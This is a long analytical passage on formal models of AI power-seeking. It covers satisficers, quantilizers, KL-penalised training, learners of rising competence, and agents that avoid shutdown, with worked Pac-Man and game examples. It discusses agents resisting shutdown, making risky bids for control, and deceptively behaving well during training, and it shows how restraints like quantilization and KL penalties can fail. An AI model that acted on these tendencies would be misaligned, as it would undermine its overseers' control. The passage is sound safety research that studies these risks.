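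The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's table of these probabilities contains a slip. According to the caption, survival is strictly likelier than death for four of the six goals under every rule in the table. That is true of the maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann agent, but for the satisficer it is true of only two goals. Their theorem is still correct. No goal makes this satisficer likelier to die than to live, and two is at least n times zero for any n, so the theorem's inequality holds at every strength even though the agent is indifferent between life and death under most of its goals.

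Satisficing can make it harder to design an agent that accepts shutdown. Suppose there are a thousand fruits, and Pac-Man has a goal that ranks death first. A maximizer with this goal always dies, but a satisficer whose threshold admits 100 outcomes dies only 1% of the time, because death is one of 100 acceptable outcomes. Once three or more outcomes pass the threshold, survival is at least twice as likely as death under every goal. If the designer raises the threshold until only death passes, the agent becomes a maximizer again.

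### Starting from behaviour that people trust

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a version of satisficing called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as an agent that takes a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base might weight each action by how likely a person is to perform it, and MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. If the base gives seizing resources a low probability, the quantilizer will be less likely to do it.

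A common objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since that is an excellent way to get a good enough result. MIRI also describes how quantilizing could avoid this problem. Building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, because people seldom hand their decisions to a maximizer, so the base distribution would give that action a low probability.

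Turner and Tadepalli's theorem uses a quantilizer with a different base, which gives every available outcome lottery the same probability, so death, the cherry and the apple get a third each. At q = 2/3 this Pac-Man draws from his two favourite outcomes and behaves exactly like the satisficer with a threshold of 3. His average survival is two thirds at every q. Staying close to such a base provides no protection against power-seeking, because a Pac-Man who draws directly from it already survives two times in three, and with a thousand fruits he would survive 99.9% of the time.

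Taylor's proposal falls outside the theorem because a base distribution drawn from human behaviour makes some outcomes likelier than others, regardless of their utilities. Turner makes the more general point that changing the utility function doesn't retarget an agent that imitates. A Pac-Man agent that copies a human player acts the same way whether death has a utility of 10 or 0. Training or directing such an agent to score well on some goal makes it retargetable, and the symmetry argument gradually starts to apply.

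### A ceiling on unusual acts

A quantilizer comes with a guarantee that a satisficer lacks. Imagine laying out everything the base might do along a line, from best to worst, and giving each act a length equal to its base probability. The whole line has length 1. The quantilizer keeps the first stretch, of length q, throws away the rest, and multiplies what remains by 1/q so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. An act that lies wholly inside the stretch ends up 1/q times as likely as before. An act that straddles the end gets less than that, and one beyond the end gets nothing. So for every act:

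P(act) ≤ (base probability of the act) ÷ q

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) gives a formal proof of the inequality. Summing the inequality over all power-seeking acts shows that their total probability is at most their probability under the base divided by q. If that base probability is one in a thousand, the ceiling is 1% at q = 0.1 and 10% at q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 the ceiling is 100%, so it no longer limits power-seeking.

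This ceiling doesn't depend on the agent's goal or on how many futures power would open up. Taylor proved a matching result about harm. In MIRI's summary, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of following the base, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. No other strategy that keeps expected harm within the same limit achieves higher expected utility.

Whether the agent reaches the ceiling depends on its goal. Under one possible base, Pac-Man goes left and dies with probability 98% and takes each fruit with probability 1%, so he almost never keeps his options open.

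| Fraction kept (q) | Survival if death is worth 10 | Survival if death is worth 5 | Survival if death is worth 0 | Average survival | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.98 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

As q falls, Pac-Man's average chance of survival rises from 2% to two thirds, but a little optimization first cuts it in half. When he discards the worst 2% of what the base might do, he loses both fruits if his goal ranks death first and one fruit if it ranks death second. The average returns to 2% only at q = 0.5. Each further halving of q doubles the average until q reaches 0.02, where he keeps only the two fruits under goals that rank death last.

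At q = 0.1, death is more likely than survival under all six goals, even though survival offers two outcomes and death only one. The theorem's guarantee of n = 2 fails here because it assumes a uniform base, and this base is not uniform. As q falls, survival first becomes more likely than death under the two goals that rank death last, and only once q is below 0.04.

The ceiling applies to one choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as a plan with several unusual steps illustrates. Suppose gaining power takes three steps, and the base takes each with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The base then completes the plan once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes over whole plans with q = 0.1 completes it at most once in 100,000. If the agent instead quantilizes each step separately with the same q, each step can have a probability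 as high as 0.1, so the agent can complete the plan as often as once in a thousand attempts. For a ten-step plan, the maximum increase over the base is a factor of ten when the agent quantilizes over whole plans and ten billion when it quantilizes each step.

### Training with a penalty for departing from the base

Developers of language models often use a softer restraint. They begin with a model that imitates human text and train it to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original. If p is the trained policy, the training objective has the same form as Ortega and Lee's, with the base as the prior policy and b in place of T:

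(expected utility under p) − b × (sum over outcomes of p × ln(p ÷ base))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when p often does things that the base would hardly ever do. b sets how heavily the objective penalises departing from the base. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at b = 0 the objective does not involve the base.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short derivation of the policy that does best on this objective. First rewrite each utility u as b × ln(e^(u/b)), which lets you combine the two terms into one:

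b × (sum over outcomes of p × ln(base × e^(u/b) ÷ p))

Let Z be the sum of base × e^(u/b) over all outcomes, and let p* be the policy that gives each outcome the probability base × e^(u/b) ÷ Z. The objective then equals b × ln Z minus b times the divergence of p from p*. The first part doesn't depend on p. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is p* itself:

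probability of an outcome = (base probability × e^(u/b)) ÷ Z

With a uniform base, this is the Boltzmann formula again, and average survival never changes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the base as the prior and the reward as evidence. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a weaker penalty corresponds to a stronger update, and no penalty corresponds to an infinitely strong one.

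With the base that dies 98% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| Penalty (b) | Survival if death is worth 10 | Survival if death is worth 5 | Survival if death is worth 0 | Average survival | Orbit share | Average decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0/6 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 0/6 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 4.3% | 0/6 | 95.7% |
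| 2 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 62.1% | 24.4% | 2/6 | 83.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 60.2% | 99.6% | 53.3% | 4/6 | 86.6% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 4/6 | 100% |

Average survival and orbit share both rise as the penalty weakens, mostly once it is already fairly weak. Halving b from 10 to 5 adds less than two percentage points to average survival, while halving it from 2 to 1 adds 29. Decisiveness falls at first, because this Pac-Man starts out nearly certain to die, and the outcome becomes uncertain before he becomes nearly certain to do what his goal favours.

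A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make an act at most ten times as likely as the base does, however much it values the act. The penalty sets no such limit, because a large enough utility can outweigh any base probability above zero. Suppose the base performs an act once in a thousand times, b = 1, and there is only one alternative. If the act is worth 5 more than the alternative, the trained agent performs it 13% of the time. If it is worth 10 more, the agent performs it 96% of the time. Even an act with a base probability of one in a billion reaches a probability of 50% when it is worth about 21 more than the alternative.

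This matters most when errors in the reward have heavy tails, meaning that they are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't protect against such errors. For example, moving 1% of an agent's behaviour onto that one-in-a-billion act produces a divergence of about 0.15. If the reward for the act is 1,000 too high, the agent gains 10 in expected reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.15 at b = 1.

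Developers often adjust b during training to keep the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen level. So stopping training early can limit the divergence as b does, although the formula describes only the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end.

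### Why the rise is clearest here

The Pac-Man with a trusted base supports the popular claim about power-seeking better than any earlier agent. The Pac-Man who made mistakes at each step also sought power more as he became more rational, but the effect was large only when there was a dangerous corridor, and it came from his getting better at carrying out a plan. The Pac-Man with a trusted base could always have reached a fruit in one easy move. He seldom did because the behaviour he started from seldom did, and optimization weakened that habit.

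A base that rarely seeks power is also a more realistic starting point than one that picks final outcomes at random. Language models, for example, start as imitators of people, who mostly don't try to take over the institutions they work for. If most of the goals someone might train into such a base favour power, then harder training should increase power-seeking on average.

The effect is much larger with more options. Suppose Pac-Man has a thousand fruits, the base probability of death stays at 98%, and the other 2% is divided equally among the fruits. His goal assigns 10 to one outcome and 0 to all the others. Averaged over the orbit, he survives 2% of the time when the penalty is very large, 32% at b = 1 and 99.9% when the penalty is close to zero.

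But the rise stops at the share of goals that favour survival, which is two thirds with two fruits and 1,000/1,001 with a thousand. Weakening the penalty moves the agent from the base's behaviour to whatever its goal favours, without changing the goal. Under the two goals that rank death first, survival falls from 2% to zero, so a designer who has managed to instil one of those goals would make the agent safer by optimizing harder.

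Whether weakening the penalty raises or lowers average survival also depends on the base. Suppose the base survives 98% of the time, with 49% for each fruit. Weakening the penalty now lowers average survival from 98% to 97% at b = 5, 71% at b = 1 and two thirds near zero. So an argument that training will increase power-seeking needs a premise about how the untrained model behaves, as well as one about its likely goals.

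### Can anyone trust the base?

All this assumes that someone has a base policy that rarely seeks power. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilization with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Choosing at random from the heap is probably safe even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the usual answer, but a very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave a quantilizer with almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's errors.

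A base can also look safe only because it rarely achieves anything. Suppose that out of 1,000 equally likely plans, 990 achieve nothing and ten achieve something useful, one of them by seeking power. The base seeks power 0.1% of the time, so the ceiling at q = 0.1 is 1%. If the ten useful plans rank highest, the quantilizer will return a useless plan 90% of the time. Operators who rerun it until they get a useful plan will get the power-seeking one 10% of the time, which is ten times the ceiling.

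Carey splits what the designer wants into an explicit reward and an unknown remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least −k over human demonstrations. If the remainder can never be positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q from it. This guarantee fails if the remainder can be arbitrarily good or bad. Some human actions might then do enormous harm that others offset with enormous good, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones. Only pure imitation has a guarantee in that setting. The ceiling on the probability of seeking power still holds, but a low probability may no longer mean low expected harm.

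Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel without falling over. In all three, agents that maximized the reward did badly at the real task, and quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Much of the quantilizers' advantage over the maximizers therefore seems to have come from the demonstrations. None of the tasks measured power-seeking, so the results bear on it only by analogy.

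Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise probably the most serious objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers have only a model that imitates the trusted policy, and staying close to that model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose those people would never take some action. An imitator trained on limited data can't rule the action out, so it gives it a small probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet it sometimes takes that action, which makes its divergence from the people infinite.

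The problem gets worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is a rival that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts actions that pursue reward almost perfectly. Both fit the past data equally well. The rival gets less weight only because its program must also describe the event, the reward and a search procedure, which makes it a little longer.

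If the extra program for reward-seeking behaviour takes 20 bits, the imitator gives that behaviour a probability of about one in a million when the event arrives. Under a penalty with b = 1, a utility advantage of about 14 raises that probability to about one half. The length of the extra program doesn't depend on how well the demonstrators behaved, so using careful demonstrators doesn't solve the problem.

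More data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest events are no longer unprecedented, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build, and real models may generalize differently. Cohen and colleagues did find a mild form of the problem when they tuned a language model.

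They suggest replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The base would be an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, instead of spreading probability over things its teachers might do. In theory this restores the protection, but they couldn't test it because this imitator is also intractable.

Even when the base is trustworthy, limiting how strongly an agent optimizes makes it less capable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this limit is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it weakens the agent's planning at harmless tasks as much as at harmful ones. A company that wants more performance from such an agent can lower q or b, but this also weakens the protection.

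## Learning algorithms of rising competence

Unlike nearly every agent discussed so far, a learning algorithm has to discover which outcomes exist. Turner and colleagues treated perfectly optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and expected later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. Turner and Tadepalli took up that work and offer the most direct argument that power-seeking grows with capability. They claim that better training algorithms are more retargetable, so the agents they train seek power under more of the rewards someone might choose.

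### Redirecting a training process

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which turns a reward function into a policy, usually with some randomness. They treat power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. The process is retargetable from A to B with n = 3 if, for every reward function that trains agents to favour A, three reshuffled versions train them to favour B. The reshuffled versions must also be reward functions that someone might plausibly use, and no two reshuffles may produce the same one. If these conditions hold, at least three times as many reward functions in each orbit train agents to favour B as to favour A.

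That step is a theorem, and it applies to anything with a parameter, whether or not the parameter describes a goal. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man receives a whole number from 1 to 6 and dies only if it is 1. Changing the 1 to any of the other five numbers makes him survive, though the number has nothing to do with what he values.

It is much harder to show that a real learning algorithm is retargetable. The one learner for which Turner and Tadepalli prove it is very simple. It has five actions, each with a fixed payoff, and 100 trials in which to try them. It usually repeats the action that has paid best so far, but with probability ε it explores. One try is enough to learn what an action pays. After training, it always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff. Its chance of having found the best action after T trials is at least:

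1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

The proof treats this probability as practically 1 after 100 trials, without specifying ε. The formula gives a lower bound of 92% for ε = 0.1 but only 22% for ε = 0.01, so the argument works only if the learner explores a fair amount. If it does, any group of four actions beats the fifth with n = 4.

More training doesn't strengthen this tendency. If the learner starts with the same estimate for every action and breaks ties at random, the four actions together have an average probability of 80% after any number of trials, for the same reason that temperature didn't change Pac-Man's average. The orbit share falls from 100% for an untrained learner to 80% for one that always finds the best action.

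The result is also about actions, not their consequences. In the imagined opening of *Montezuma's Revenge* where only the ladder is safe, the four actions it favours are all fatal.

### Leaving the first room

As a closer test of power-seeking, Turner and Tadepalli ask whether training produces a player that leaves the first room of the game. The reward is again a weighted count of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. Of these items, only the key is in the first room, and the player needs it to open the doors.

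DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learns to play Atari games, isn't good enough to leave the room, and no choice of reward weights for the four items can retarget it to do so. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from another group's report that DQN scored zero in the game. Picking up the key earns points, so a player with no points has no key and can't open a door. The inference is reasonable, although a trained player's zero score doesn't strictly rule out that it picked up the key by chance during training.

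The paper next considers an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, which contain a sword. It assumes that every item has a different positive weight. If training produces a player that stays in the first room, the paper argues, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two weights then makes the player leave to get the sword. So at least as many weightings make the player leave the first room as make it stay.

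Turner and Tadepalli also say that the player can finish with both the key and the sword, which complicates this argument. With any positive weights, having both items is worth more than having the key alone, so a player that had found its best option would always leave, and there would be nothing to retarget. The swap matters only for a player that can get either item but not both. Their conclusion holds in both cases, and is stronger when the player can carry both.

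Their last learner is Go-Explore, which can explore the breadth of the level and remember how to get back to what it has found. They think it is probably good at exploring even with such a sparse reward, and therefore more retargetable than the others. They don't prove this. Their three-quarters guarantee for the whole level concerns a perfect maximizer, which doesn't need to learn. (They state that result for all weights, but the last line of the proof covers only positive ones.)

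Numbers make the progression from DQN to Go-Explore easier to judge. Suppose the player can finish with only one item and always goes for the most valuable one it knows how to get. There are 24 ways to assign four different weights to the four items.

| Items the player knows how to get | Weightings under which it leaves | Orbit share |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| Key, sword | 12 of 24 | 50% |
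| Key, sword, torch | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Key, sword, torch, amulet | 18 of 24 | 75% |

Here the tendency to leave grows with competence, but in jumps that get smaller. Finding the sword adds 50 percentage points, and finding the amulet adds eight. If the player could carry the key along with the sword, the share would go from 0% to 100% at the first discovery and stay there as exploration improved.

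### From games to the world

Turner and Tadepalli call their more general claim speculation. They "expect increasingly impressive algorithms to be increasingly retargetable", partly because an algorithm that can train agents for many tasks is more useful than one that can train only room cleaners. If a player is rewarded only for remaining at the start of a game, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If the reward is at the end of the game instead, most algorithms available in 2022 would fail because they would never reach it. An algorithm that explores well enough would learn to finish the game, so moving the reward from the start to the end would change what it learns to do.

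They give the same explanation for why the reinforcement learning agents of the time didn't resist being switched off. They think surviving against the designers' wishes would have been optimal for most reward functions, but the agents couldn't learn such complicated behavior. If so, agents that could learn it would tend to resist.

Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that highly capable agents may come to optimize goals represented inside them, and that different rewards would instil different goals. "Insofar as this speculation holds", they say, the theory predicts that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward. The theorem supports the last step of this argument, from retargetability to a tendency to seek power. It doesn't show that better algorithms are more retargetable, or that training on different rewards produces agents with correspondingly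 different goals.

### When better learning raises power-seeking

Even if better algorithms are more retargetable, the tendency needn't rise steadily, because n is only a guaranteed minimum, and a higher minimum doesn't imply a higher actual share. Suppose Pac-Man is a learner. The ghost is right beside him, so he always discovers death during training. He discovers each fruit with probability d, independently of the other. After training he reliably gets the best outcome he has found, so unlike the step-by-step agent, he makes no errors in carrying out a plan. His average probability of survival over the six goals is d − d²/3.

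| Chance of finding each fruit (d) | Survival if death is worth 10 | Survival if death is worth 5 | Survival if death is worth 0 | Average survival | Orbit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0/6 |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 19% | 9.7% | 0/6 |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 51% | 27% | 2/6 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 41.7% | 2/6 (two tied) |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 99% | 63% | 4/6 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 4/6 |

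Average survival rises smoothly as Pac-Man gets better at exploring. The orbit share jumps when d passes 29% and again when it passes 50%. Both reach a maximum of two thirds, the same as for a perfect agent.

But this rise in survival depends on the ghost being easy to find and the fruits being hard to find. Suppose Pac-Man knows about both fruits but has not yet discovered death. He always survives until he discovers it, and then dies under the two goals that rank death first, so better exploration lowers average survival from 100% to two thirds.

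A learner that knows a outcomes in A and b outcomes in B, all with different utilities, ends in B under b/(a + b) of the orbit if it can reach all of them and takes the best. This share rises when the learner discovers another outcome in B and falls when it discovers another in A. A more competent learner therefore seeks power under more goals if the outcomes it newly discovers require power more often than the ones it already knew.

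In many environments, outcomes that require no special resources are probably easier to reach, so a learner finds them early and takes longer to discover those that require power. This is a better reason to expect power-seeking to grow with competence than anything in the cases about noise, but it rests on an assumption about where the outcomes lie, which the theorems don't establish.

Turner's prediction about Minecraft, a game with a vast open landscape, relies on the same assumption. He imagines rewarding a player for ending up in one particular patch of the map out of all those within a million blocks of the start. A poor learner will wander near the start. Most of the patches a better learner could reach are far away, so it should learn to tame a horse and travel through the Nether, a region where each block crossed counts for eight in the ordinary world. Turner predicts that this kind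 of convergence will increase as training procedures become more competent, though he notes that his theorems don't technically cover Minecraft.

Suppose a player can reach anything within 1,000 blocks on foot but needs a horse to go further. The number of patches within a given distance grows with the square of that distance. A learner that can get 1,000 blocks away therefore never needs the horse, one that can get 2,000 blocks away needs it for three quarters of its possible targets, and one that can get 10,000 blocks away needs it for 99%. Past the 1,000-block threshold, the need for the horse rises smoothly towards certainty, as is popularly claimed, because nearly all the places worth reaching are far away.

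### The option that a learner never finds

Turner also gives an example where learning breaks the symmetry that the theorems need. An agent has a trillion actions, of which two lead to chocolate, half of the rest lead to candy, and the other half lead to a hug. A learner that tries actions at random finds candy and the hug almost immediately. After a billion tries, it has a 0.2% chance of having found chocolate, and it needs about 350 billion tries for an even chance. Until it finds chocolate, moving the highest reward from candy to chocolate doesn't redirect it there. With unlimited time, the learner becomes optimal and the theorems apply again.

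If A contains candy and B contains chocolate and the hug, the average probability of B rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as the learner becomes likely to find chocolate. If A contains chocolate and B contains candy and the hug, it falls from 1 to 2/3. The learner and its environment are the same in both cases, so whether competence strengthens the tendency depends on whether A or B contains the outcome that is hard to find.

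Turner's condition for trained agents allows some of this unevenness. Swapping the rewards must make the outcome in the larger set at least as likely as its counterpart in the smaller set was before the swap. A learner may therefore find the larger set easier to reach, but not harder. Weak learners will often fail this condition, since gaining power usually takes more skill than doing without it. Turner points out that researchers could test the condition in simulations by swapping rewards and checking whether the trained policies change to match.

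As mentioned for the step-by-step Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a converging procedure shows its final tendency after a finite time. This applies to learning too, and any effect of random starting values would be gone by that time.

The conjecture doesn't cover what happens before that time, when more calculation can make Pac-Man less likely to survive. In another value iteration example, the ghost is one move to his left and both fruits are five moves to his right. His estimates all start at zero, and each round of calculation lets him see one move further. Before the first round he has no preference, so he turns right half the time. After one round he can see the ghost but not the fruits, so he goes left if death is worth 10 or 5 and flips a coin if it is worth 0. His chance of survival, averaged over those three values, falls to one in six. It stays there until the fifth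 round, when he can see the fruits and it rises to two thirds.

### Goals that fit the training

All these counts allow any rearrangement of the reward, but developers choose the rewards they train agents on. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the tendency to seek power persists once training has narrowed the agent's possible goals.

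Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, modelled as a reward function, that may differ from the reward used in training. The only requirement is that the agent's behaviour in training is optimal for that goal, and many goals can meet it. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the compatible goals.

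The agent then faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down. From this situation, it can't return to any state it saw in training. All rewards are zero or positive, and the agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once. If it stays on, it can revisit some states repeatedly.

Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. If we swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting, shutdown becomes a bad choice, because the agent could collect the larger reward many times. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. If there are n suitable states to swap with, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data.

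A state is suitable if the expected number of visits to it, discounted for delay, is more than 1. If the agent can reach a state in d steps and then stay there, that number is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. Suppose there is one such state at every distance from the agent.

| Discount rate (γ) | Furthest suitable state | Guaranteed share that avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 50% |
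| 0.9 | 22 steps | 95.7% |
| 0.99 | 459 steps | 99.8% |

Only the agent's patience changes from row to row as the guarantee approaches certainty, and an impatient agent can be perfectly rational, as the impatient Pac-Man was. Krakovna and Kramar don't vary how well the agent pursues its goal. They define its policy as optimal on the training data, and their proof also requires it to act optimally in a situation it has never seen. Their result therefore can't show that power-seeking rises with rationality, because every agent in it is already perfectly rational.

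Better training on the same situations doesn't help either. It can rule out more goals based on what they imply about states the agent has visited, but the swaps involve only states it hasn't visited. Within this model, a developer could reduce the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown only by training it in situations like the new one.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random, which Turner thinks is false. He points to a network that learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in or near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for that corner and searched for the cheese more strongly once it was there. Turner had predicted roughly this behavior from what training had reinforced. A goal chosen at random from those compatible with training would hardly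 ever produce this behavior, since most such goals have nothing to do with cheese or corners.

Krakovna replied that the paper aims to predict power-seeking, not behaviour in general. She would expect the motivations Turner describes to lead to some power-seeking as well. Turner said he also expected instrumental convergence from agentic systems, but that the paper offered no valid argument for it. His objection seems strong against the n/(n + 1) figure, which means little if training favours some compatible goals far more than others.

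### Turner's later doubts

Turner objects more broadly that these papers lead readers to treat reward as what an agent wants. In many training methods, reward determines how to adjust the network after it has acted, strengthening whatever computations led to the action. The resulting agent may care about something that accompanied reward in training, or may not maximize any single quantity. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that training on reward needn't produce an agent that robustly optimizes it outside training.

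This makes the 2021 theorems a weaker guide to trained agents, because they assume that an agent's goal is its reward function. It affects the retargetability theorem less, because that theorem requires only that changing the reward changes the agent's behaviour in the right way. Applying the theorem to a particular training process still requires showing that this happens.

Turner has drawn a similar distinction. When he announced the 2022 paper, he wrote that the 2021 paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly" and that the newer one makes it less. He called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment, but said he was proud of the older paper. He also added a warning to his introductory post on the 2021 results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying he expects the post to harm readers' research intuitions unless they have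 already absorbed his argument about reward.

He went further in his exchange with Krakovna, writing that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and that he would "sometimes fantasize about retracting one or both papers". His stated reason was that the terminology makes readers worse at reasoning about realistic trained systems. He didn't claim to have found an error in the proofs.

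Turner has since proposed a route to power-seeking that doesn't involve counting goals. People train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or computing resources. Training then repeatedly reinforces whatever in the system led it to seek power. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that the system ends up seeking power for its own sake.

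One critic replied that this is hard to tell apart from ordinary instrumental convergence. In an unpredictable world, it is sensible for an agent to keep some savings or buy spare computing capacity, even if it can't say what for. The two explanations could be told apart only where extra power clearly doesn't help. An agent that wants power as a means should not take it there, while one that training has taught to value power for its own sake might.

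If Turner is right about this route, the effect of competence depends on what training rewards. A better learner would more thoroughly pick up whichever habit its tasks reward, whether that is power-seeking or restraint.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how an agent with harmful goals might behave well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalize anything else. The high reward it earned would then reinforce those goals. After training, when it noticed that its situation had changed, it would seek power more openly. In that case, a more competent agent could look less power-seeking throughout training because it would better predict what its supervisors would penalize.

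## Rational agents with more options or better-learned goals

An agent that already chooses perfectly can still become more capable. It may become able to bring about more outcomes, which can give it more reason to seek power. It may also learn more accurately which goals its makers wanted it to have, which could make it less likely to want power at all.

### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney models an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some forks the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome. The agent cares only about final outcomes and gets no reward along the way. A plan for the whole tree produces a lottery over final outcomes, so the agent's position at any fork can be described by the set of lotteries it can still bring about from there.

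The agent's utility function is drawn from a symmetric distribution, so reshuffling which outcomes get which utilities produces an equally likely function. The distribution is also regular, meaning that every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability. Agents that value all outcomes equally have probability zero, because Tarsney doesn't count them as having goals.

He then defines power in four ways, and proves how strongly each one attracts an agent with a random goal.

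| Definition | Position X gives more power than Y if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y offers, with room to shift probability in any direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y if Y's outcomes swapped labels | Is at least as likely to choose X |
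| Permuted interiority | X would surround Y if Y's outcomes swapped labels | Is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |

A fork between the cherry and the apple gives Pac-Man more power by inclusion than a one-way door to the cherry. Three of his six goals rank the apple above the cherry, so under those he takes the fork. Under the other three, he is indifferent between the fork and the door and flips a coin, so the overall probability that he takes the fork is 75%.

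The choice between turning right and dying is a case of permuted inclusion, because Pac-Man can no longer reach death after turning right. Survival is optimal for two thirds of the orbit here, but permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee a majority. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of these two. Yet the agent takes the single lottery whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second, which is true for half of the orbit.

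Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns that some definitions of power make it true but uninteresting that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his proofs about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they also show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks for power, and that they cover more familiar goals, such as survival and information. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival usually gives it at least as much power. Free information can't shrink an agent's options either, since the agent can always ignore it.

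### A risky bid for control

A small tree illustrates what capability adds. Suppose that if Pac-Man does nothing, death, the cherry and the apple are equally likely. He can instead make a bid for control, which kills him with probability p. If the bid succeeds, he can choose any outcome and give it probability (1 + 2c)/3, where c is his degree of control, leaving each of the others with probability (1 − c)/3. At c = 0 he controls nothing, and at c = 1 he has what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

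With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, doing nothing is worth 5 under all six goals. A successful bid is worth 5 + 5c, so the bid as a whole is worth:

p × (value of death) + (1 − p) × (5 + 5c)

If the bid carries no risk, all six goals favour it whenever c is above zero. This follows from interiority, since even a little control lets Pac-Man shift probability towards whatever he likes best. A risk deters him only when death is worth 0 to him, and even then he makes the bid if p is less than c/(1 + c).

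| Control (c) | Chance of getting the outcome he chooses | All six goals favour the bid if the risk of death is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 93.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

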